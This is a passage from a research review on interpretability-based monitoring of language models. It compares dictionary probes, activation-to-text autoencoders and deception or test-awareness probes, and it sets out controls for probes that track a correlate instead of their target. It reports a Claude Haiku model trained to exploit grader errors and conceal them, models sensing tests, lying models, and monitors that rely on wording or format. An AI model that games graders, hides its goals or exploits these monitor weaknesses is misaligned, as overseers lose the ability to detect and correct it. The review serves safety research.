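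Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured dictionaries. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, or mislabelled some examples. On average, the dictionary did not help in any of these conditions. Probes with 128 features generally did better than those with 16, which suggests that the dictionary often spread a property over many features.

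Dictionary probes also often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. A single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUROC of 0.99, but the AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations of those texts because the feature responded mainly to the English phrase. A feature with a clear label can therefore be narrower than the concept the label describes.

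Pooling by feature helped dictionary probes win more often, but the gain shrank when ordinary probes could pool too. Dictionary probes that read only the last token beat the ordinary methods 2.2% of the time. Using each feature's maximum across the text raised this to 19.6% while the ordinary probes still read only the last token, but it fell to 8.7% once they could also use attention pooling. That is a small number of wins across 60 tasks, though pooling each feature separately may still help on particular tasks.

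In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for a task closer to monitoring. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on a different kind of prompt. Dictionary probes did worse than linear probes trained on the full activations. Partly for this reason, the team gave lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader move at Google DeepMind from reverse-engineering networks to solving specific safety problems.

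These results make a plain probe the sensible default when labelled examples exist. They are weaker evidence about the best possible dictionary, because Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect list of features might give a probe only a small advantage. They found that newer types of dictionary brought a slight but not statistically significant improvement. They also cite a study in which dictionary probes performed better on safety-related data, although the competing probes used only one token.

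### Finding properties that nobody labelled

A comparison on labelled tasks cannot test the main argument for dictionaries, that they may reveal something unexpected. Kantamneni and colleagues found two examples. In one, a feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but it often did not match the labels in a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of the sentences it flagged were indeed ungrammatical. Votes from three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from a quarter of the original labels.

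In a second dataset, of text by people and by ChatGPT, a feature for punctuation distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82. The researchers found that the ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. However, they could have found both problems with ordinary probes. Logistic regression also picked out the mislabelled sentences, and the probe for ChatGPT text responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on millions of tokens of other text. In the grammar task, though, the single feature was more accurate than the ordinary probe on the sentences with wrong labels.

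Der and colleagues provide a better example of discovery without labels. They examined a chat assistant's reply that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when the correct answer is 88. The most active features in an ordinary dictionary concerned digits and arithmetic. In a dictionary they had trained on averaged activations, without any information about which replies were wrong, one of the top features was described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles".

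This result favours a dictionary, but one that reads a coarse signal. Der and colleagues averaged the activations over each turn, meaning one complete message from the user or the assistant, before training the autoencoder. They expected averaging to remove details of individual words and keep properties that persist through the message, such as its topic and tone. The table gives the squared reconstruction error as a fraction of the squared length of the activations:

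| What the dictionary learned to rebuild | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn averages | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Single tokens | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Both | 0.116 | 0.167 |

An error above 1 is worse than guessing zero for every number, so the first dictionary is useless for single tokens. The second does poorly on averages because an average is very different from any single activation. If each of 100 tokens has 100 active features and few of these appear in more than one token, the average contains thousands of faint features, and the dictionary can keep only about 128. The order of the steps therefore matters, and someone who has stored only averages should use a dictionary trained on averages.

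The dictionary trained for both tasks uses half its features to rebuild the average and all of them to rebuild each token, with little loss on either task. It also has a feature for incorrect puzzle answers, so a developer may not have to choose between averaged and per-token records.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June, which summarises this work, also reports two tests with a language model as judge. The judge picked the right turn from ten candidates 74% of the time when given the averaged features, and 95% of the time when given ordinary features, which often identify particular words. But it chose the averaged features over the ordinary ones as a full description of the turn 77% of the time. These figures are better evidence of a general difference than the puzzle and the other illustrations, which Der and colleagues chose by hand to show the contrast. Neither test measures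 how often the features would reveal a safety problem.

Anthropic's researchers use dictionaries for that purpose. They typically start with a transcript that shows worrying behaviour and look at which features are active. They have found features for distress and for awareness of being tested this way, and can use them as probes to monitor other transcripts. The main difficulty is that even a short transcript can have thousands of active features, many of which reflect only grammar or particular words.

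### Translating activations into text

A newer approach replaces the dictionary with a language model that describes an activation in words. *LatentQA* (2024) trains a model to answer open-ended questions about activations, such as what instructions a user has given. This requires training examples with known answers, and the model can guess a plausible answer from the question itself.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid both problems. One copy of a language model turns an activation h into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild h from the text alone. Training reduces the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction ĥ:

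L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Before this stage, the researchers trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text. Without this training, some runs produced garbled descriptions even though the reconstructions improved. The finished versions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The descriptions can be much more specific than a list of features, and researchers don't have to decide in advance what to ask.

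During testing of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript, these descriptions mentioned Russian well before any obvious clue in the prompt. This led researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They later found such examples.

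They also tried to detect whether Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested. For each transcript, they described the activations at 50 random tokens and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its written output. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations.

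Counting a transcript as aware if any of its 50 descriptions mentions a test has the same weakness as maximum pooling. If each description had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also changed conditions that should affect awareness. More realistic prompts generally lowered the measured rate. Adding a direction associated with testing to the activations raised it, and subtracting that direction lowered it. This is good evidence that the descriptions respond to something related to awareness, although the rates don't estimate how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

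Random sampling can also miss a short episode. If a remark occupies 40 tokens of a 4,000-token response, 50 random tokens have only about a 40% chance of including any of it. In one evaluation, the model's responses mentioned suspicion of a test more often than the descriptions did. Sampling explains only part of this gap, because the descriptions of tokens right next to such remarks did not mention a test.

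The most direct comparison with dictionaries was an audit of a modified Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained the model to exploit known errors in the systems that grade models during training, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent investigated the model with different sets of tools. With text descriptions, the agent could identify the underlying cause of the model's behavior even without the training data. A sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

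Both tools had learned from general text without examples of the hidden goal, but the comparison was not entirely equal. The model that wrote the descriptions began as a copy of the one under investigation, so it already had the same hidden knowledge, and some descriptions could reflect that knowledge instead of the contents of the activation. This may not matter for an audit, since the auditor finds the cause either way, but it does matter if the description is supposed to show what the model represented at a particular moment.

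The choice of layer mattered too. Descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned the grading errors, while those from two thirds of the way through often mentioned the habits but not the errors.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text did not mention. Claims about a general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several nearby tokens. The researchers could check statements about the text but had no comparable way to check statements about what the model was thinking, so they used the descriptions to form hypotheses and tested these by other means. In one case, features from a dictionary helped confirm why Opus 4.6 had ignored the result of a calculation tool.

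The compute needed to generate descriptions is another limit. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every activation in a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to describe in full. A linear probe or a sparse autoencoder would take much less compute to run on every token.

The Jacobian lens takes less computation to read concepts from a model's middle layers. A Jacobian records how small changes in an activation affect later results, and the lens averages these effects over many token positions to produce one linear map per layer. According to Anthropic's October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, a few very noisy positions can distort the average. An improved version groups similar activations, fits a map to each group and gives little weight to groups with poor results. It revealed the intermediate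 steps of a model's reasoning better than the original lens did.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team originally hoped to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable components and working out how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) described a shift towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating activations into text was proving tractable.

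The shift also reflects a greater need for monitoring. Developers often look for problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. There have also been more incidents to investigate, including attacks by AI models on real computer systems, and explaining them often requires knowing what the model was considering when it acted.

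Anthropic now monitors its deployed models using tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. False statements in the descriptions are one reason for caution, because a monitor that relied on them could raise an alarm about something the model never represented. If a description left out a dangerous intention, the omission would be harder to notice, because nobody has a complete list of what an activation contains.

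## Whether a successful readout tracks its target or a correlate

A monitor can be accurate because it detects the intended property or because it detects something that usually accompanies it. The same uncertainty kept the V1 dispute going for two decades and led philosophers and neuroscientists to ask what a successful readout shows.

### From decoding to representation

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise an inference they call the decoder's dictum. According to the dictum, if researchers can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. They take a pattern to represent information only if the rest of the brain uses the pattern because it carries that information.

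They reconstruct the case for the dictum before attacking it. The brain has to read its own signals, so whatever a population of neurons represents must be decodable somehow. A single neuron could combine its inputs in roughly the same way as a linear classifier, so if such a classifier can extract the information, other neurons presumably can too. Kamitani and Tong warned against nonlinear classifiers for a related reason: a flexible classifier's success may reflect its own abilities more than the tuning of the neurons.

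Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are also "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference between conditions, whether or not the brain does. Their main example is orientation in V1, because researchers knew that V1 neurons encode orientation but still could not say which signal the classifier used. Motion fits the dictum less well. Most neurons in the motion area V5/MT+ encode direction, while fewer than half of V1 neurons are sensitive to motion. Yet one fMRI study classified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from V5/MT+. In fMRI, the classifier's inputs are also voxel values, which no neuron receives, so the comparison with a single neuron is weaker than it is for recordings of individual cells.

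*Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* also notes that a powerful decoder might classify images from recordings of the retina, although image classification is not the retina's main purpose. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* simulated a binary code for numbers and decoded it using the numbers' decimal features. A successful readout therefore may not even show what format the information is stored in.

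Ritchie and colleagues think that predicting behaviour helps but is not enough to show that the brain uses the decoded information. They describe an experiment in which people judged shapes, and classifiers could decode shape category from both early visual areas and the lateral occipital cortex, which is involved in recognising objects. Decoding succeeded when people answered correctly and failed when they answered wrongly only in the lateral occipital cortex. This suggests that people's answers depended on that area, but an area can also carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses. Ritchie and colleagues prefer tests based on a model of how people decide. For example, people should respond faster when a brain pattern lies further from a classifier's boundary, because the decision should be easier. Some experiments have found this.

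Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, separate several relations that the word "represents" tends to combine. A response r is sensitive to a feature s if it carries information about s, and decoding accuracy measures this. It is invariant to another feature n if n makes no difference to r once s is fixed. It is functional if later processes use it. They illustrate the danger of a correlate with ripe and unripe apples. Suppose half the apples are ripe, 90% of the ripe ones are red and 90% of the unripe ones are green. A brain area that responds only to colour then reveals ripeness with 90% accuracy and carries 0.53 bits of information about it. The remedy is to measure sensitivity with colour held fixed:

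conditional sensitivity = I(s; r | n) / H(s | n)

Here H(s | n) is the uncertainty about ripeness that remains once the colour is known. The area responds identically to ripe and unripe red apples, so the conditional sensitivity among red apples is zero. This check works only if the researcher thought to record colour.

### When prediction is enough

A developer might answer that a monitor doesn't need to identify what a model represents. Ritchie and colleagues mention a precedent in brain-machine interfaces that move a cursor or a prosthetic limb. The engineers who build these interfaces pay little attention to whether the decoder resembles anything in the brain. Similarly, a probe that detects deception through a correlate is useful as long as the correlate and deception occur together.

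A readout's target and its correlate may stop occurring together when the setting changes. Suppose a cue appears in 95% of deceptive training texts and 5% of honest ones. A monitor that flags every text containing the cue catches 95% of deceptive texts, with a 5% false-alarm rate. If only 10% of deceptive texts contain the cue after deployment, the monitor catches only 10% of them, and this failure doesn't show up in its false-alarm rate.

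*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports such a gap. Its lie detectors had overall AUROCs of 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Most of the deceptive responses came from a model instructed to deceive. The detectors scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on those responses, but only between 0.53 and 0.72 on uninstructed lies. Uninstructed lies made up only 9% of the deceptive test responses for the smaller model and 4% for the larger, so they hardly affected the overall figures. Some of the gap could arise because uninstructed lies are subtler, but they are also the lies that are most important for a deployed monitor to catch.

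A correlate can also fail when the developer updates the model, because training may change how easily the model's activations can be read. Repeating the original accuracy test would detect a loss of signal on familiar examples, but it would miss a new form of deception that those examples don't include.

### Control tasks

In language research, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) presented an early and influential test of what a probe's accuracy means. Hewitt and Liang worried that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of revealing something the network had already computed. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model.

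For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and used it wherever the word appeared. If "dog" drew label 17, every "dog" was a 17. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
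|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe is not meaningfully better at grammar, but it is far better at memorising. Selectivity also ranked ELMo's first and second layers in the opposite order from accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may have come from making the word easier to identify.

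*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. The random labels therefore measure one ability of a probe and may be a poor baseline for others.

More recent controls test whether a specific suspected confound explains a probe's success. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could predict well from position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position, so that position could not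 explain any advantage of the real labels over the shuffled ones. All 50 probes did better with the real labels, by 0.28 AUROC on average in one model and 0.26 in the other.

A control with random labels would not expose a correlate. A probe trained on randomly labeled prompts would be right about half the time on new ones, so a probe that was 98% accurate with the real labels would look highly selective even if it relied entirely on the wording.

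### Requests for bombs and bread

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes probes that seem to track a correlate of their target instead of the target itself. The researchers trained classifiers to separate malicious requests from harmless ones, using the last token's activation in seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets.

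One probe for detecting malicious requests in Llama-3.1-70B was 99.4% accurate on familiar data but recognised only 0.5% of the malicious requests in HarmBench, a standard collection that was new to it. At the same threshold, it flagged 5.4% of the harmless requests in another new dataset. A badly placed threshold cannot fully explain why the probe flagged harmless requests more often than malicious ones.

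Wang and colleagues then investigated what the probes had learned. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the familiar data. Wording was therefore sufficient for the task, as the radial map was for decoding orientation, but this does not show that the probes used wording. In a more direct test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request and kept its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes accepted only 8% to 37% of these harmless requests and flagged the rest as malicious. When GPT-4o also rephrased the requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

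This is good evidence that the probes relied on how the requests were phrased. The rephrasing result is less conclusive because GPT-4o may have made the requests more similar in style to the harmless training data. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

Probes do not always collapse in this way. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained probes on several safety datasets and tested each probe on a dataset it had not seen. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC on HarmBench was 0.81. Adding a short instruction after the user's message to classify the input as malicious or benign raised it to 0.91. Across datasets, this instruction raised the model's AUROC by an average of 3.8 points, and asking it to choose between the meaningless classes "A" and "B" raised it by 3.6. The improvement therefore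 came mostly from asking for a classification, and David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself. Better performance on new datasets makes a monitor more useful, but the probe may still rely on a cue that the new datasets share with the old ones.

### Deceptive instructions and test formats

Probes for deception have a similar weakness. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues paired identical statements with honest and deceptive instructions, so the statements' wording could not predict the label, but the instruction predicted it perfectly. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested probes of this type on responses that made no claim and so could not be lies. The probes still separated the honest instructions from the deceptive ones. On a model's own answers in a game, they did not consistently score lies higher than truthful answers.

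Bajwa and Poesio's results fit this explanation. In their role-playing scenarios, the honest and deceptive versions had the same prompt but different answers. They also used a set of 54 examples in which the model's answer was identical in both versions and only the system prompt differed. On that set, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.992, far higher than any probe achieved in the role-playing scenarios.

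False statements that deceive nobody can also trigger deception probes. *Position* (2026) tested the probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on sarcasm, games where the user asks for wrong answers only, characters such as a medieval peasant who would not know the truth, and requests to recite or translate someone else's deceptive line. The probes often gave many false alarms.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) interprets similar evidence more favourably. The choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in its probes' performance, while the choice of training data explained only 2.5%. It concludes that the probes detect an intention to deceive, which depends more on the instruction than on the subject. But if the probes detected the wording or presence of the instruction, their performance would also depend heavily on the system prompt. To separate these explanations, researchers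 need cases where the instruction and the intention differ.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, made a separation of this kind for test awareness. Earlier probes had learned to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova added requests from real users, rewritten as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue-comprehension test, which look like chat. A standard probe learned only from the usual contrast, while a paired probe learned from all four groups. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe for Llama-3.1-8B classified as tests:

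| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test material in casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests in casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe follows the format in every row. A more academic tone made almost no difference, so the rigid template seems to matter most.

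Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the purpose of the prompt, but the evidence for this is thin. The probe's training and test prompts came from the same four sources, so it could have learned to recognise one dialogue dataset and the style of the model that rewrote the user requests. It also classified none of the prompts from two standard collections of harmful requests as tests, although researchers wrote those prompts for testing.

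In a larger study, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked open models to judge whether prompts came from tests. The best of 37 models had an AUROC of 0.714 on ordinary transcripts, but the best score on Devbunova's four groups was 0.622, and several models fell to about chance. Probes did much better, keeping an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten prompts that made the models' own answers much less accurate. The probes therefore did not depend on exact wording. However, a rewrite can leave the topic and other cues in place, so it is a weaker test than moving a prompt's content into the opposite format.

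### Applying the V1 controls to a deception probe

The V1 experiments suggest a more systematic way to test a monitor. For a probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions, the target is lying and the suspected cue is the instruction, so researchers need both lies and truthful replies under each kind of instruction. A game in which the model should deceive a rival but not a partner gives both under a deceptive instruction. Lies under an honest instruction are harder to obtain, but scenarios that give the model a reason to lie should produce some.

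Suppose a lie raises the probe's score by a, a deceptive instruction raises it by b, and the score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1:

score = a × lie + b × instruction + noise

If lies and deceptive instructions always occur together in training, the separation is a + b, and the training data do not reveal how it divides. The table gives the AUROC for three probes that all have a + b = 2.5:

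| Comparison | Responds only to lies | Responds only to the instruction | Mixed (a = 0.5, b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies after deceptive instructions, truths after honest ones | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Truths after deceptive instructions, truths after honest ones | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Lies and truths after the same instruction | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Lies after honest instructions, truths after deceptive ones | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

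Comparing truthful replies to different instructions keeps the target, whether the reply is a lie, fixed while the cue varies, so any AUROC above 0.5 measures the influence of the instruction. To test whether the readout tracks lying itself, lies must be compared with truthful replies to the same instruction, and there must be enough of both. With only 25 of each, chance alone gives the AUROC a standard deviation of about 0.08, so a result of 0.64 would be inconclusive. With 100 of each, the standard deviation is about 0.04.

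In the last row, the probe is trained under one arrangement and tested under the reverse, as in the grating experiment with rings and wedges. A score far below 0.5 shows that the cue dominates, but not that the probe ignores lies. The mixed probe scores 0.14 even though lies raise its output. If a and b were equal, the score would be exactly 0.5, and someone might wrongly conclude that the probe had learned nothing.

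Researchers can also remove the cue from the activations, as Freeman and colleagues removed the radial map from their scans. The difference between the average activations of truthful replies after the two instructions gives a direction c for the cue, which they scale to length 1. They subtract the part of each activation x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (c·x)c

They then train a new probe on x′ and test whether it still detects lies. The subtraction can remove too much or too little. If the direction for lying has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with c, the subtraction leaves only 60% of the lying signal's original length. If the estimate of c is wrong by 10°, 17% of the cue remains. For an instruction that separated the activations by 10 standard deviations, that leaves a separation of 1.7, enough for an AUROC of 0.89. As the V1 dispute showed, researchers should judge this residue by applying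 the same subtraction to data where only the instruction varies and measuring how well they can still decode the instruction. Pratte and colleagues' correction also shows that this baseline must have the same kind of structure as the data it is meant to explain.

Finally, researchers can fit a model that has no access to the target, as the study of natural scenes did with a model that could not prefer any orientation. For deception, this could be a classifier that receives the system prompt and the question but not the reply, so its accuracy cannot come from detecting a lie in the reply. If it matches the probe, the dataset is a poor test of lie detection. If the probe does better, researchers should check whether the probe's scores still predict lies among cases that the classifier scores equally. This is the apple test with the classifier's score in place of colour.

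Researchers can design a dataset so that a classifier given only the prompt cannot predict the label. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* describes one in which the system prompt supplies some information and the reply either repeats or contradicts it, so the same prompt appears with both labels. Researchers should also hold out whole groups of related examples. In their study of arithmetic errors, Goel and colleagues tested the probe on problems with no version in its training data, and on a type of error missing from that data.

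These controls test only for cues that someone has thought of. A deception probe could pass every test for instructions and still respond to any false statement, including a joke. The sarcastic and role-playing examples in *Position* test for this because they contain statements that are false but not deceptive.

### Steering and ablation

Even a probe that tracks its target may detect information the model does not use. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. Ablation removes their component along the direction, using the same subtraction as for a cue.

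Pohl and colleagues describe an experiment in which using electrodes to stimulate neurons that prefer one direction of motion made monkeys more likely to report that direction. They cite less direct evidence for orientation in V1, where activity predicts which orientation a monkey reports even across repeats of the same image. The image cannot cause this correlation because it is identical each time, but activity elsewhere in the brain could influence both V1 and the report.

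The best direction for detecting a property is not always a good one for steering. Suppose deception raises one number in an activation by 1 and leaves another unchanged, and the noise in the two numbers has a correlation of 0.9. The best probe weights are (1, −0.9), which cancel noise as in the earlier example of two layers. Adding those weights to the activation would also lower the second number, which is unrelated to deception. Adding the difference between the averages for deceptive and honest texts, (1, 0), would change only the first number. This may help explain why Bajwa and Poesio detected deception best on new scenarios with logistic regression but steered best with the difference between averages. The pattern did not hold for sycophancy.

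They also found that steering along the direction changed the model's judgements of deception but had little effect on whether it deceived. They asked the model whether the assistant in an honest transcript had been deceptive, and measured its answer on a scale where 0 is typical for honest transcripts and 1 for deceptive ones. Their strongest steering moved the answer by 1.53 on transcripts like the training examples and by 0.35 on the role-playing scenarios. When the steered model wrote its own replies in new scenarios, a second model's ratings of how deceptive they were changed by at most 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. Each rating averaged only 24 replies, and nobody had checked the second model's ratings against human ones, so steering may still have had a small effect on the replies.

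A successful steering experiment is stronger evidence than a successful readout, but a confound in the direction can still explain the result. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B at three layers along the difference between test and deployment prompts. This changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, upwards when they steered towards "test" and downwards when they steered towards "deployment". Random vectors had no such effect, which rules out general disruption as the cause. But if the direction also contains benchmark format, the format could have changed the model's behaviour. Researchers could check this by steering along a direction estimated from format alone and comparing the effects.

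Steering or ablation may have no effect because the model stores the same information along another direction or uses it at another layer. In three other models, Nayan and colleagues steered at a single layer and found almost no effect on how well the models recognised tests. Stronger steering, or steering at more layers, might have had an effect. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that being able to detect deception does not always mean being able to control it. *Position* points out that failed steering weakens the claim that a model uses a feature, but not the claim that the feature is useful for detection. A developer therefore has no reason to discard a probe for failing a steering test if it passed the controls for likely cues.
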